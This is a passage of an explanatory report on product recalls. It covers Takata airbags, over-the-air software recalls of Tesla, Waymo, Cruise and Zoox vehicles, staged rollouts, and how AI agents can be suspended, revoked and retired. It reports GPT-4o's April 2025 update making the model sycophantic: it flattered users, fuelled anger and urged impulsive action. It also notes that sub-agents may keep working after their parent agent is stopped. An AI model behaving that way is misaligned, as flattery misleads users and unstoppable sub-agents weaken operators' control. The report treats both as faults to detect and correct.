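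The first repair campaigns with quarterly targets reached in two quarters a completion rate that earlier campaigns had taken more than five quarters to reach. Better outreach explains only part of this, because the parts shortage had largely ended by then and the newer figures counted vehicles as complete if they were probably off the road. The oldest cars in the hottest and most humid regions provide a somewhat better test, since they were under recall both before and after the December 2016 order. Their completion rate had been leveling off, much as it does in ordinary recalls of cars that old, but it rose substantially after the order.

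Between 2017 and 2018, the number of unrepaired inflators in this group fell by half. Buretta notes that this was partly because manufacturers found out which cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported. The programme had a stricter rule for subtracting such cars than ordinary recalls do. A manufacturer could subtract a car only if it was at least five years old, had been unregistered for three consecutive years, and appeared from a nationally recognised data source to be out of service.

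By January 2021, about 67 million Takata air bag inflators were under recall, and manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of them, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Three years later, GAO put the completion rate at almost 80%. That rate is high for a recall of mostly old cars, but reaching it took court-like deadlines, a full-time monitor and years of repeated contact with owners.

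A recall that tracks whole cars can miss a part that has been moved from one car to another. In March 2017, an 18-year-old woman in Las Vegas had a minor accident in a 2002 Honda Accord, and fragments of the airbag inflator injured her neck and vocal cords. An insurer had declared the car a total loss two years earlier. Somebody had then rebuilt it with an inflator from a salvaged car and sold it to her family, who had no reasonable way of knowing. The VIN still identified the Accord correctly, but nobody could use it to find out which car the airbag had come from.

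### Reminders from someone else

Much of the evidence on raising repair rates comes from trials during the Takata recall. In several of them, changing who sent the letters made a large difference. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) reports that motor vehicle departments in 23 states had helped to send letters by January 2020, and that the rate of new repairs in those states rose by about 201%. The rate roughly tripled, but from a low starting point. For example, if 1% of the remaining owners had been coming in each month, 3% would come in after the letters.

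Letters from three insurance companies did better still, with completion rates 11 to 17 times what one manufacturer expected from an ordinary letter. Insurers need current addresses to send their bills, so some of the gain probably came from reaching the right person. But the insurers could write only to their own customers, so the letters went to the owners of less than 2% of that manufacturer's unrepaired cars. Many insurers also hesitate to take part because they worry about legal risk and harm to their brand.

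Another manufacturer kept its message but sent it by certified mail. Repairs per two-week period rose by 250%, even though the cars had been under recall for at least three years. Sending a mechanic to the owner's home deals with inconvenience more directly. For one manufacturer in the door-to-door trial, the repair rate among owners who could make an appointment was 35% higher when the visitor could offer a home repair. But by January 2020, repairs at homes and workplaces made up less than 0.4% of all Takata repairs, and manufacturers could offer them to at most 20% of the remaining owners.

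Notices also work well when the owner is already dealing with the car:

| How the owner learned of the recall | Share later repaired |
|---|---|
| At an emissions test required for registration (Takata) | 54% |
| From an independent garage that was paid for repairs (Takata) | 46% |
| From an independent garage that was not paid (Takata) | 25% |
| With a registration renewal in Maryland (all recalls) | 37% |
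| Through state notices in four states, including Maryland (all recalls) | About 21% |

The first three rows come from Buretta, and both garage figures are for manufacturers that were also contacting owners in many other ways. The Maryland figure is from GAO, and the last row is calculated from NHTSA's count of 9.5 million notices and nearly 2 million repairs. The rows are not directly comparable because the cars and recalls differed. Some owners would also have come in without the notice, and NHTSA concedes that no body of scholarly research shows which messages cause owners to act. But almost half of the Maryland repairs were for recalls at least two years old, and it's unlikely that so many of those owners were about to make an appointment anyway.

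GAO recommended that NHTSA regularly study why owners do or do not respond, and that it collect and share what manufacturers learn from such trials. NHTSA agreed to both. In a GAO survey of people who work on recalls, 18 of the 36 respondents put modern notices, such as emails and texts, among the top priorities. Congress told NHTSA in 2015 to require electronic notices in addition to letters. As of April 2026, NHTSA had proposed the rule but not finalized it.

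### Making registration depend on the repair

Several governments use vehicle registration to enforce recall repairs. In Germany, an owner who ignores a recall can lose the car's registration. Australia and Japan refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and Australia reached a completion rate of 99.9%. California will not renew a car's registration if the owner has ignored an emissions recall, but it has no such rule for safety recalls. A 2015 bill in Congress would have made registration renewal depend on safety recall repairs in every state, but it did not pass.

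NHTSA objects that a general rule would most burden people with old cars, who tend to have lower incomes and may have no other way to get to work. The objection is strongest when parts are missing, because owners would lose the use of their cars through no fault of their own. German manufacturers avoid this problem by having to confirm that parts are available before a recall campaign starts. Limiting the rule to deadly defects and offering a free loan car or a repair at home would address much of the rest of the objection. Manufacturers, who sold the defective cars, would bear the extra cost.

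### Robots on their third owner

Some robot faults, such as a cracked joint or an overheating battery, need a new part rather than a software update. Recalls for these faults will probably work best for fleets. A warehouse that leases 200 robots under a maintenance contract, for example, is easy to find, and a technician already visits it. But knowing where the machines are does not guarantee a prompt repair. The US government's General Services Administration leases more than 227,000 vehicles to other agencies, and almost 12% of them are under recall at any given time. It can warn the agencies, but they have to take the vehicles in for repair.

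The owner of a second-hand household robot can be hard to reach about a recall, like the owner of an old car, and in some ways harder. The new owner may never have dealt with the manufacturer, and no motor vehicle department sends a renewal notice each year. China's 29-character code would stay with the robot after a resale, but if nobody updated the registry entry, the manufacturer would still write to the previous owner. NHTSA reports that vehicle recalls traditionally have higher completion rates than recalls of child seats and tyres, whose owners are harder to reach. Without compulsory registration, completion rates for household robots may be closer to those for child seats than to those for cars.

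Old robots are also likely to contain parts from other robots. A repairer could fit a used arm from a recalled model to a robot that was never under recall, as happened with the airbag in Las Vegas. The arm therefore needs its own identifier, and the registry needs to record which robot it is on now. Manufacturers would also have to keep spare parts for models they stopped selling years ago, or be able to make them again. Otherwise, a refund may be the best remedy they can offer.

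Robots could display recall notices themselves, which is an advantage over most of the cars in NHTSA's figures. Some new cars already do this. A typical system displays the message when the driver starts the car and repeats it every seven days until the driver dismisses it. If the car is still unrepaired after 90 days, the cycle begins again. The message reaches whoever is using the machine, even if the owner's address on file is outdated. In the example with 1,000 cars, all 1,000 owners would learn of the recall instead of 800. If 75% of them responded, dealers would repair 750 cars instead of 600.

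The owners of the other 250 would know about the defect but not act on it. A registration office can require car owners to get the repair, and someone else could do the same for robots that work in public or through a platform. Ride-hailing companies told GAO that they suspend cars with an open "Do Not Drive" recall until the owner has dealt with it, and a delivery company or a building manager could treat robots the same way. But an owner doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using a robot that only cleans their kitchen.

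## Recalls carried out by software update

If a fault is in the software, the manufacturer can send a correction over the internet, so even an owner who ignores every recall notice may get the repair. Carmakers call this an over-the-air update. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised recall of this kind to 2014, when Tesla corrected voltage fluctuations that could start fires. American law treats such an update as a recall, so the manufacturer still files a defect report and writes to owners, but owners don't need to make an appointment.

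The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The manufacturer works out which software versions have the fault and looks up which vehicles run them.
2. Engineers write a correction, test it and sign it with the manufacturer's private key.
3. Each vehicle downloads the file over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, checks the signature and installs the new version while parked. In many cars the owner has to agree first.
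4. The vehicle restarts and sends its new version number to the manufacturer.
5. The manufacturer counts the updated vehicles and reports the total to NHTSA.

Because each vehicle sends its software version number, the manufacturer can see which ones still run the old version and retry the update, even if it has the wrong address for the owner.

### Completion rates with and without a workshop

Tesla carried out two of its 2023 recalls by software update. After eight quarters, it had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The other recall covered about 120,000 cars whose doors could unlock in a crash, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V862* (2026) lists 99.4% of them as updated.

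Two recalls that required new parts or a mechanic did much worse over the same number of quarters. Tesla had dealt with 147 of 194 cars with the wrong driver's airbag (76%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026), and 105 of 137 cars whose steering wheel could come off (77%), according to its *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026). Owners in the second group had a very strong reason to visit a workshop, yet Tesla took three years to reach all 137. Both recalls were tiny, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few forgetful owners.

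The updates were also faster. By the end of March 2024, less than four months after Tesla filed the Autopilot recall, 89.7% of the cars had the new software. By the fifth quarterly report, 98.4% had it. In NHTSA's study of ordinary recalls, the rate for major manufacturers at the same point was 61%.

The last cars took much longer. Between the fifth report and the eighth, Tesla updated fewer than 9,000 more, leaving 23,728. Tesla did not subtract any cars as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable. Out of two million cars, some were probably scrapped over the two years without being updated, so the true completion rate may be above 98.8%.

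Despite such completion rates, NHTSA (2025) classes every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk, along with airbag recalls and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles. A completion rate counts the cars that have the new software, whether or not it fixes the defect. For example, an update that reaches 99% of cars but works in only 60% of those fixes about 59% of all affected cars, fewer than a workshop repair that reaches 61% and always works.

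### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, but people who use such systems tend to trust them too much and stop paying attention (AgriNews, 2023). Tesla checked for hands on the steering wheel, but some drivers found the check easy to fool. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, after several Teslas had driven into emergency vehicles parked on highways, and looked at 322 crashes involving Autopilot.

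NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for every model with any version of Autopilot, telling NHTSA that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The update made the visual warnings more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to turn on and off. It added checks when drivers turned Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights. According to Teslarati, it could also suspend a driver from Autosteer for repeatedly failing to pay attention.

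On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether Tesla's recall had fixed the Autopilot faults. Cars that already had the update had been involved in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That number is hard to interpret on its own, because more than 1.8 million cars had the update and some would have crashed with any software.

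NHTSA's test is better evidence. Its staff covered the cabin camera and compared cars with the old and new software, but found no difference in when driver warnings began. The test examined only one part of the remedy, and the update may have helped drivers who did not cover the camera. But a driver who wants to misuse Autopilot is quite likely to cover it.

Another problem was that the owner had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse that choice later. A car could therefore count towards the 98.8% with that part switched off.

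It is unclear how far NHTSA's query had progressed by late 2026. The agency has to judge whether drivers pay more attention than before, which it cannot determine by counting software installations.

Some repairs are easier to check than others. NHTSA investigated a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, and Tesla recalled them with an over-the-air update. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* reports that NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, after owners' complaints had fallen. Drivers notice at once when the steering becomes heavy, so a drop in complaints is decent evidence that the repair worked. Complaints are weaker evidence of whether an update has fixed driver inattention, because drivers rarely complain about being able to look at their phones while using Autopilot.

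### Fleets that belong to one company

Waymo avoids most of the work that made the Takata recalls so slow, because it owns every car and has no other owners to find or persuade. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* makes this point about a 2026 recall of nearly 3,800 cars, in which Waymo could apply an interim remedy immediately.

Cruise and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have recalled their fleets in the same way:

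| Filed | Company | Fault | Vehicles | When the cars got the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cruise | Misjudged the movement of articulated buses | 300 | Two days after a crash |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Could pull over after a crash when it should stay still | 950 | Before any return to driverless service |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | By the end of 2024 |
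| May 2025 | Zoox | Could move off after a crash with a person beside it | 270 | May 2025 |
| December 2025 | Zoox | Crossed the centre line near junctions | 332 | By December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Waymo | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Waymo | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | 3,791 | Interim limits by 20 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Waymo | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 16–29 June 2026 |
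| November 2026 | Waymo | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Responded poorly to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | By 6 November 2026 |

In most of these cases, as with the school buses, the cars had the correction before the company filed its report.

Cruise's second recall followed an October 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and started to pull the car over with the pedestrian underneath. The corrected software was supposed to keep the car still after such a crash. It was never properly tested on the road because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service.

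Eighteen months after Cruise's recall, an e-scooter rider collided with a Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move again but did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox recalled all 270 of its vehicles and changed what they do after a crash. The two faults were not identical, but both cars moved when they should have stayed still. Cruise's filing was public, but a recall only obliges a manufacturer to correct its own product, and no one has to test whether a competitor's product would do the same thing.

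### Waymo's return to the construction zones

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes the clearest case of a fault that seemed to come back. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

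Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The corrected software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority as hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June, 79 days after the first event. Waymo had begun resuming freeway trips four days earlier.

Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly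 drove onto the shoulder.

California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on a remedy. Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt.

The July filing describes entry into "construction zones" and the November filing describes entry into closed lanes, so the underlying errors may differ, though the danger to a road worker in the lane is much the same. Waymo might have fixed the error it found in June and left another that produces the same behaviour, which is a common way for software repairs to fail. A useful check after a recall therefore covers the dangerous behaviour in every situation, as well as the particular error that the engineers corrected.

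The other November recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. It is too early to know whether the software update worked.

Waymo had no full correction ready for the problem of flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Waymo changed its maps and limited where and when the cars could drive in bad weather, as NHTSA notes in its reply to the company, while engineers worked on the software. Such a limit can take effect much sooner than a correction and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, though Waymo loses some fares.

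### Did the school-bus update work?

NHTSA's query of November 2026 is based largely on the finding that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. That finding is less damning than it looks, because Waymo had deployed the faulty release broadly for only about two months in 2025, while nearly a year passed between the correction and the query.

Suppose the cars passed ten stopped buses a month for two months before the update and two a month for twelve months afterwards. There would be more incidents after the update (24) than before it (20), even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. If the fleet grew over that time, the rate per car would have fallen even further. NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus to measure the update's effect. It has said it will look into the causes of the incidents that followed the update.

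Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is mildly encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. For example, Waymo's filing shows that the company identified the first event of September 2025 through its own monitoring and that no citation followed.

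A recall also raises the question of when a defect counts as cured. Waymo told NHTSA that, before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It seems fair to hold the company to the remedy it described, which was that the car would remain stationary. A robotaxi that illegally passed school buses half as often as people do would arguably still make the road safer, and Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. But removing a fault that thousands of cars share is easier than changing the habits of thousands of drivers.

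### One mistake in every car

The seven Waymos that drove into closed lanes on 18 May all made the same mistake, and a software update can introduce such a mistake as easily as it can remove one. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* lists 1,212 affected vehicles for Waymo's May 2025 recall. Eighteen months later, each recall covered 4,488. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000.

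A remote recall works only if the machine can still receive updates. If a faulty update prevents that, the manufacturer has to send letters and mechanics instead. The most expensive example so far was in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and so could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

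An attacker who takes over the update system can also use it to reach every unit. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds discovered that spies had hidden a back door in updates that up to 18,000 organisations had installed. Checking the signature did not expose the back door, because the attackers had inserted it before SolarWinds signed the updates. Manufacturers can reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve a release and by having a second team build the software separately to see whether the results match. Some danger will remain as long as manufacturers can change every machine remotely.

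Vehicles without an over-the-air update channel can still be attacked remotely, and they are harder to repair. In 2015, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its mobile connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The company could not send the repair over that connection, so it mailed USB sticks to the owners.

### Staged release and rollback

The usual protection is a staged release, in which a new version goes to a small part of the fleet first and expands to more machines only if it works well. A rollback returns the machines to the previous version, which they normally keep in a separate part of their storage.

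Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots, and a new version contains an unknown fault that causes one collision per 500 robot-days. If collisions happen independently, the expected results are:

| Release | Robots | Days | Expected collisions | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 | 2 | 40 | Practically zero |
| First stage | 100 | 5 | 1 | 37% |
| Second stage | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | About 0.005% |

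If the company releases the version to everyone and needs two days to notice the fault and roll back, it can expect 40 collisions. If it starts with 100 robots, it can expect one in that first stage. The first stage has a 37% chance of passing without a collision, in which case the company moves on to 1,000 robots and will probably have its first collision within a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision in the first stage, it would have to run the 100 robots for about 15 days.

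Real robots also collide for other reasons. If the old version causes one collision per 1,000 robot-days, the company would expect 0.5 collisions in the first stage with the old version and 1 with the new one. It couldn't tell from a single collision which version is worse. In the second stage it would expect 5 and 10. Ten collisions would be a strong warning, because the old version would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. Staging therefore works well against severe or frequent faults and rather badly against rare ones, unless the company runs each stage for a long time.

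A staged rollout also works only if someone compares the groups. Anthropic's staggered changes to Claude Code could have made the faults easier to isolate, but they only made the complaints harder to interpret. A provider of hosted agents can send 1% of new sessions to a new version without changing anything on users' computers, but it needs a measure of quality that would show if the work got worse.

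When an update fixes a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages prolongs the danger. Suppose the old version in the example is the faulty one, and the correction works. Ten days of staging would leave most of the robots on the old software, and they would have about 95 collisions while they waited. Waymo took twelve days to give its whole fleet the school-bus correction, and the last related citation is dated three days before it finished. Keeping uncorrected machines away from the dangerous situation would avoid this choice between testing and speed, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways.

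Rolling back software requires an earlier version without the fault. Waymo probably had one in the school-bus case, because the behaviour first appeared with the release of 20 August 2025. Returning to the previous release might have stopped the behaviour sooner, although the cars would have lost every other improvement made since. The freeway recall covered software dating back to March 2022, so Waymo had no safe version to return to, and the only quick remedy was to stop driving on freeways.

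### Remote corrections of robots

Robot makers have also begun to fix deployed robots by software update, so far mostly to correct security flaws. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. It let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. Unitree replied that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers gradually.

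In 2024, strangers took over some Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, steered them around and shouted insults through their speakers. Ecovacs promised a security update for November, after a researcher had objected that an earlier fix was inadequate.

Neither correction came with quarterly counts like those Tesla files for its cars, so it is hard to know how many of the robots still have the flaw. Some owners also have good reason to keep their robots offline, particularly after hearing that strangers can take them over, but an offline robot does not receive the correction.

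Installing an update also takes more care in a humanoid than in a parked car, which stays where it is when its computer restarts. A standing humanoid needs its software to keep its balance, so the manufacturer has to wait until the robot is sitting down or hanging in its frame, and in an emergency that may be too late.

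## Suspending, replacing and retiring AI agents

A software update doesn't help when nobody yet knows how to fix the fault, or when the operator no longer trusts the agent at all. Someone then has to stop the agent and decide later whether to restore, replace or retire it.

### From registered to retired

A registry needs to record at least four states for AI agents. A registered agent has an entry but has not started work. An active agent is working and holds a valid credential. A suspended agent must stop work but may return, while a retired agent never returns under the same identifier.

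| Change | Typical reason | What the operator and registry do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to active | The agent has passed its tests | Issue a credential |
| Active to suspended | A suspected fault, a stolen key, or a contact who no longer answers | Stop all work but keep the memory and logs |
| Suspended to active | A false alarm, or a correction that passed its tests | Issue a new credential and restart tasks gradually |
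| Active or suspended to retired | A replacement, the end of a contract, or a fault nobody can correct | Cancel all credentials, close accounts and keep the record |

Suspension should require less evidence than retirement because it is easier to undo. Two duplicate payments may justify pausing an agent for an afternoon, even though they prove very little about it. Suspensions need some limit, since otherwise a competitor could stop an agent just by complaining about it. The registry could record who asked for a suspension and why, and let the suspension lapse after a few days unless somebody confirms the fault.

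Parts of an agent can retire at different times. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model's identity lasts until somebody retrains the model, a running process is short-lived, and delegated authority lasts as long as the grant. Marlow stopped using Model 1 in April but kept its name and its permission to spend money. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity, so a company has to connect these endings itself.

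The record has to outlast the agent because people often discover faults late. If the company retires Marlow in December and a year later an auditor finds the wrong payments from March, the auditor needs to know which release Marlow was running on each date, which sub-agents it started and who was responsible for it. A supplier who wants to prove that Marlow signed a disputed order also needs Marlow's old public key. The record should give the exact time the company cancelled that key, since an order signed before then may be genuine but a later one probably came from a thief.

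For the same reason, nobody should reuse the identifier A-17. Marlow's memory is harder to handle because it may contain private correspondence. The company could delete that correspondence sooner than the rest of the record. A copy of the record in the registry would survive even if the company went out of business.

### What has to stop

Suppose the company suspends Marlow on a Friday evening by cutting off its access to the model. On Monday, the payment system sends out the transfers that Marlow approved on Thursday, because a queued payment doesn't need a model. A sub-agent with its own account continues to order paper. To stop Marlow completely, the company has to deal with five things:

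1. Scheduled tasks. Cancel queued payments and timers that would start the agent again.
2. Credentials. Revoke the agent's keys and tokens, and end any sessions in which it is already logged in.
3. Sub-agents. Find every agent that Marlow started, and stop each one. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can have separate memories and independent credentials, so they may carry on without the agent that created them.
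4. Model access. Block the agent's requests to the model, or shut down the model if it runs on the company's own machines.
5. Memory. Lock it so that investigators can read it but no replacement can inherit its mistaken notes.

The company can do this quickly only if it has a list of Marlow's accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million business accounts belonging to programs and machines, which found 144 such accounts for every human one. That is too many to search by hand during an emergency. Afterwards, the company should try each old credential to check that services reject it, and watch for further activity under A-17.

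Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause trouble. If Marlow has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, its replacement may pay again. Each task therefore needs points where it is safe to stop, and a note of what remains to be done.

### How revocation fails

The company controls its own computers, but it depends on suppliers and banks to refuse Marlow's revoked credential. Websites have had the same problem for decades. A website's certificate is a signed file that ties its address to a public key, much as Marlow's credential ties A-17 to one. If a thief steals the private key, he can pose as the website until browsers stop accepting the certificate. Revocation is supposed to work like this:

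1. The website's owner notices the theft and asks the company that issued the certificate to revoke it.
2. The issuer adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list, with the time and reason. It may also run a service that answers questions about single certificates.
3. A visitor's browser finds the address of the list or service in the certificate and looks up the certificate's status.
4. If the issuer has revoked the certificate, the browser refuses to connect.

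The first step failed on a large scale after April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers steal private keys without leaving a trace. A Northeastern University study of the million most popular websites found that most of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced. Among domains that did get a new certificate, 60% did not revoke the old one, so a thief with the old key could still use it. Without revocation, a fifth of those old certificates would have stayed valid for at least two more years.

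Browsers often skipped the third step, checking whether a certificate had been revoked. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that no mobile browser checked for revocation. Chrome relied partly on a short list from Google that contained 0.35% of all revoked certificates. The full lists were awkward to use because one could be as large as 76 MB.

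When a browser asked whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer, it usually connected anyway, which engineers call "soft-fail". This keeps websites reachable when an issuer's server is down, but an attacker on the same wireless network can disable the check by blocking the request. Liu and colleagues describe a stalemate in which website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because revocations were rare.

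Firefox now checks certificate revocations comprehensively on the user's own device, and Mozilla's *CRLite* describes it as the first and only browser to do this quickly and privately. But *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) calls revocation "rarely effective in practice", because most browsers still soft-fail, meaning they accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked.

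The same could easily happen with agents. A shop loses a sale if it turns away a good customer's agent because the registry is slow to respond, but someone else may bear most of the loss if it accepts a revoked agent. Shops will therefore be tempted to soft-fail, accepting agents when the registry doesn't respond. They could do this for price enquiries but require a response before accepting a large order.

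### Credentials that expire by themselves

Browser makers and certificate issuers have responded by making website certificates expire sooner. A browser can check a certificate's expiry date against its own clock, without contacting anyone. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a website certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. All four browser makers and 25 issuers voted in favour, and five issuers abstained. The ballot calls relying solely on revocation "untenable" and describes expiry dates as "incredibly reliable".

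Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, has offered certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that they reduce the need for revocation but website owners have to opt in. In July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted the default 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

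If a key leaks at a random moment, the thief can use the certificate for, on average, half its life. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 23 days for a 47-day one and just over three days for one that lasts 160 hours. With the five-minute tokens that Drake suggests for agents, the average would be two and a half minutes. To suspend Marlow, the issuer would stop giving it new tokens, and every supplier that checks the expiry time would soon refuse its orders.

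Short token lifetimes make everyone more dependent on the issuer. If its servers fail for an hour, every agent with a five-minute token has to stop, including those working properly. The issuer also has to prevent the thief from using the stolen key to request new tokens. Expiry limits only Marlow's access to other systems, so Marlow can still delete files on its own computer. A service that checked its token at login may also leave it logged in for days.

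### A hosted model: GPT-4o

A provider can stop a hosted model without waiting for any of these services. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

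OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. None of them had to install anything or be listed in a registry.

Finding the fault was harder than removing it. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such a trial is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people may like overly agreeable answers. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

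OpenAI had much more trouble when it tried to retire GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user with a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Appeals to users' rights were more common in posts with complaints about losing a choice, although the study could not show that one caused the other.

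OpenAI announced the final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of 500 million people, that would be half a million. Users protested a second time despite the two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February removal. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement.

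Neither study can show how many of GPT-4o's users objected, because both counted posts under a protest hashtag, and accounts in Wu's collection wrote almost ten posts each on average. But the protests do show that a provider can have the technical power to withdraw a model without being fully free to use it. Wu notes that OpenAI described GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The warmth that people wanted back may have been part of what worried OpenAI, so a fault of this kind can make a model harder to withdraw.

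OpenAI also used a narrower measure. In September 2025, its head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. This amounts to suspending a model for one kind of task. It limited the risk without removing GPT-4o, but the protesters also complained about it.

### Businesses that stay on a fixed version

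Businesses that have spent months testing an agent do not want its model to change overnight, so providers let developers request a fixed version and keep it until they choose another. In OpenAI's programming interface, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` is a fixed version of GPT-4o, while `chatgpt-4o-latest` gave developers the newer version used in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, but the fixed version was still the most recent one listed when Wu wrote about it in August. A registry entry that listed GPT-4o only as "retired" would therefore have been wrong for many businesses.

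Keeping a fixed version protects a business from faults in later updates, but it also preserves existing faults. Before moving Marlow to a new model, the company would have to run old invoices through both models, compare the results, adjust the prompt and get someone to approve the change. A company with twenty agents may have to do this for each one, and the people who wrote the original prompts may have left.

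Providers give businesses time to switch models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations that depend on an older model can turn it on for a limited transition period. When OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT in February 2026, Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 for six more days, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, also from OpenAI.

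Extending access to a model past its retirement date is sensible when the model is merely old, but it prolongs the harm when the model is dangerous. A provider's contracts could specify months of notice for an ordinary retirement and immediate withdrawal for a serious safety fault. Customers would then have a reason to keep a tested substitute ready, but few will do so if they expect the provider to grant an extension every time.

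### Why nobody can call back open-weight copies

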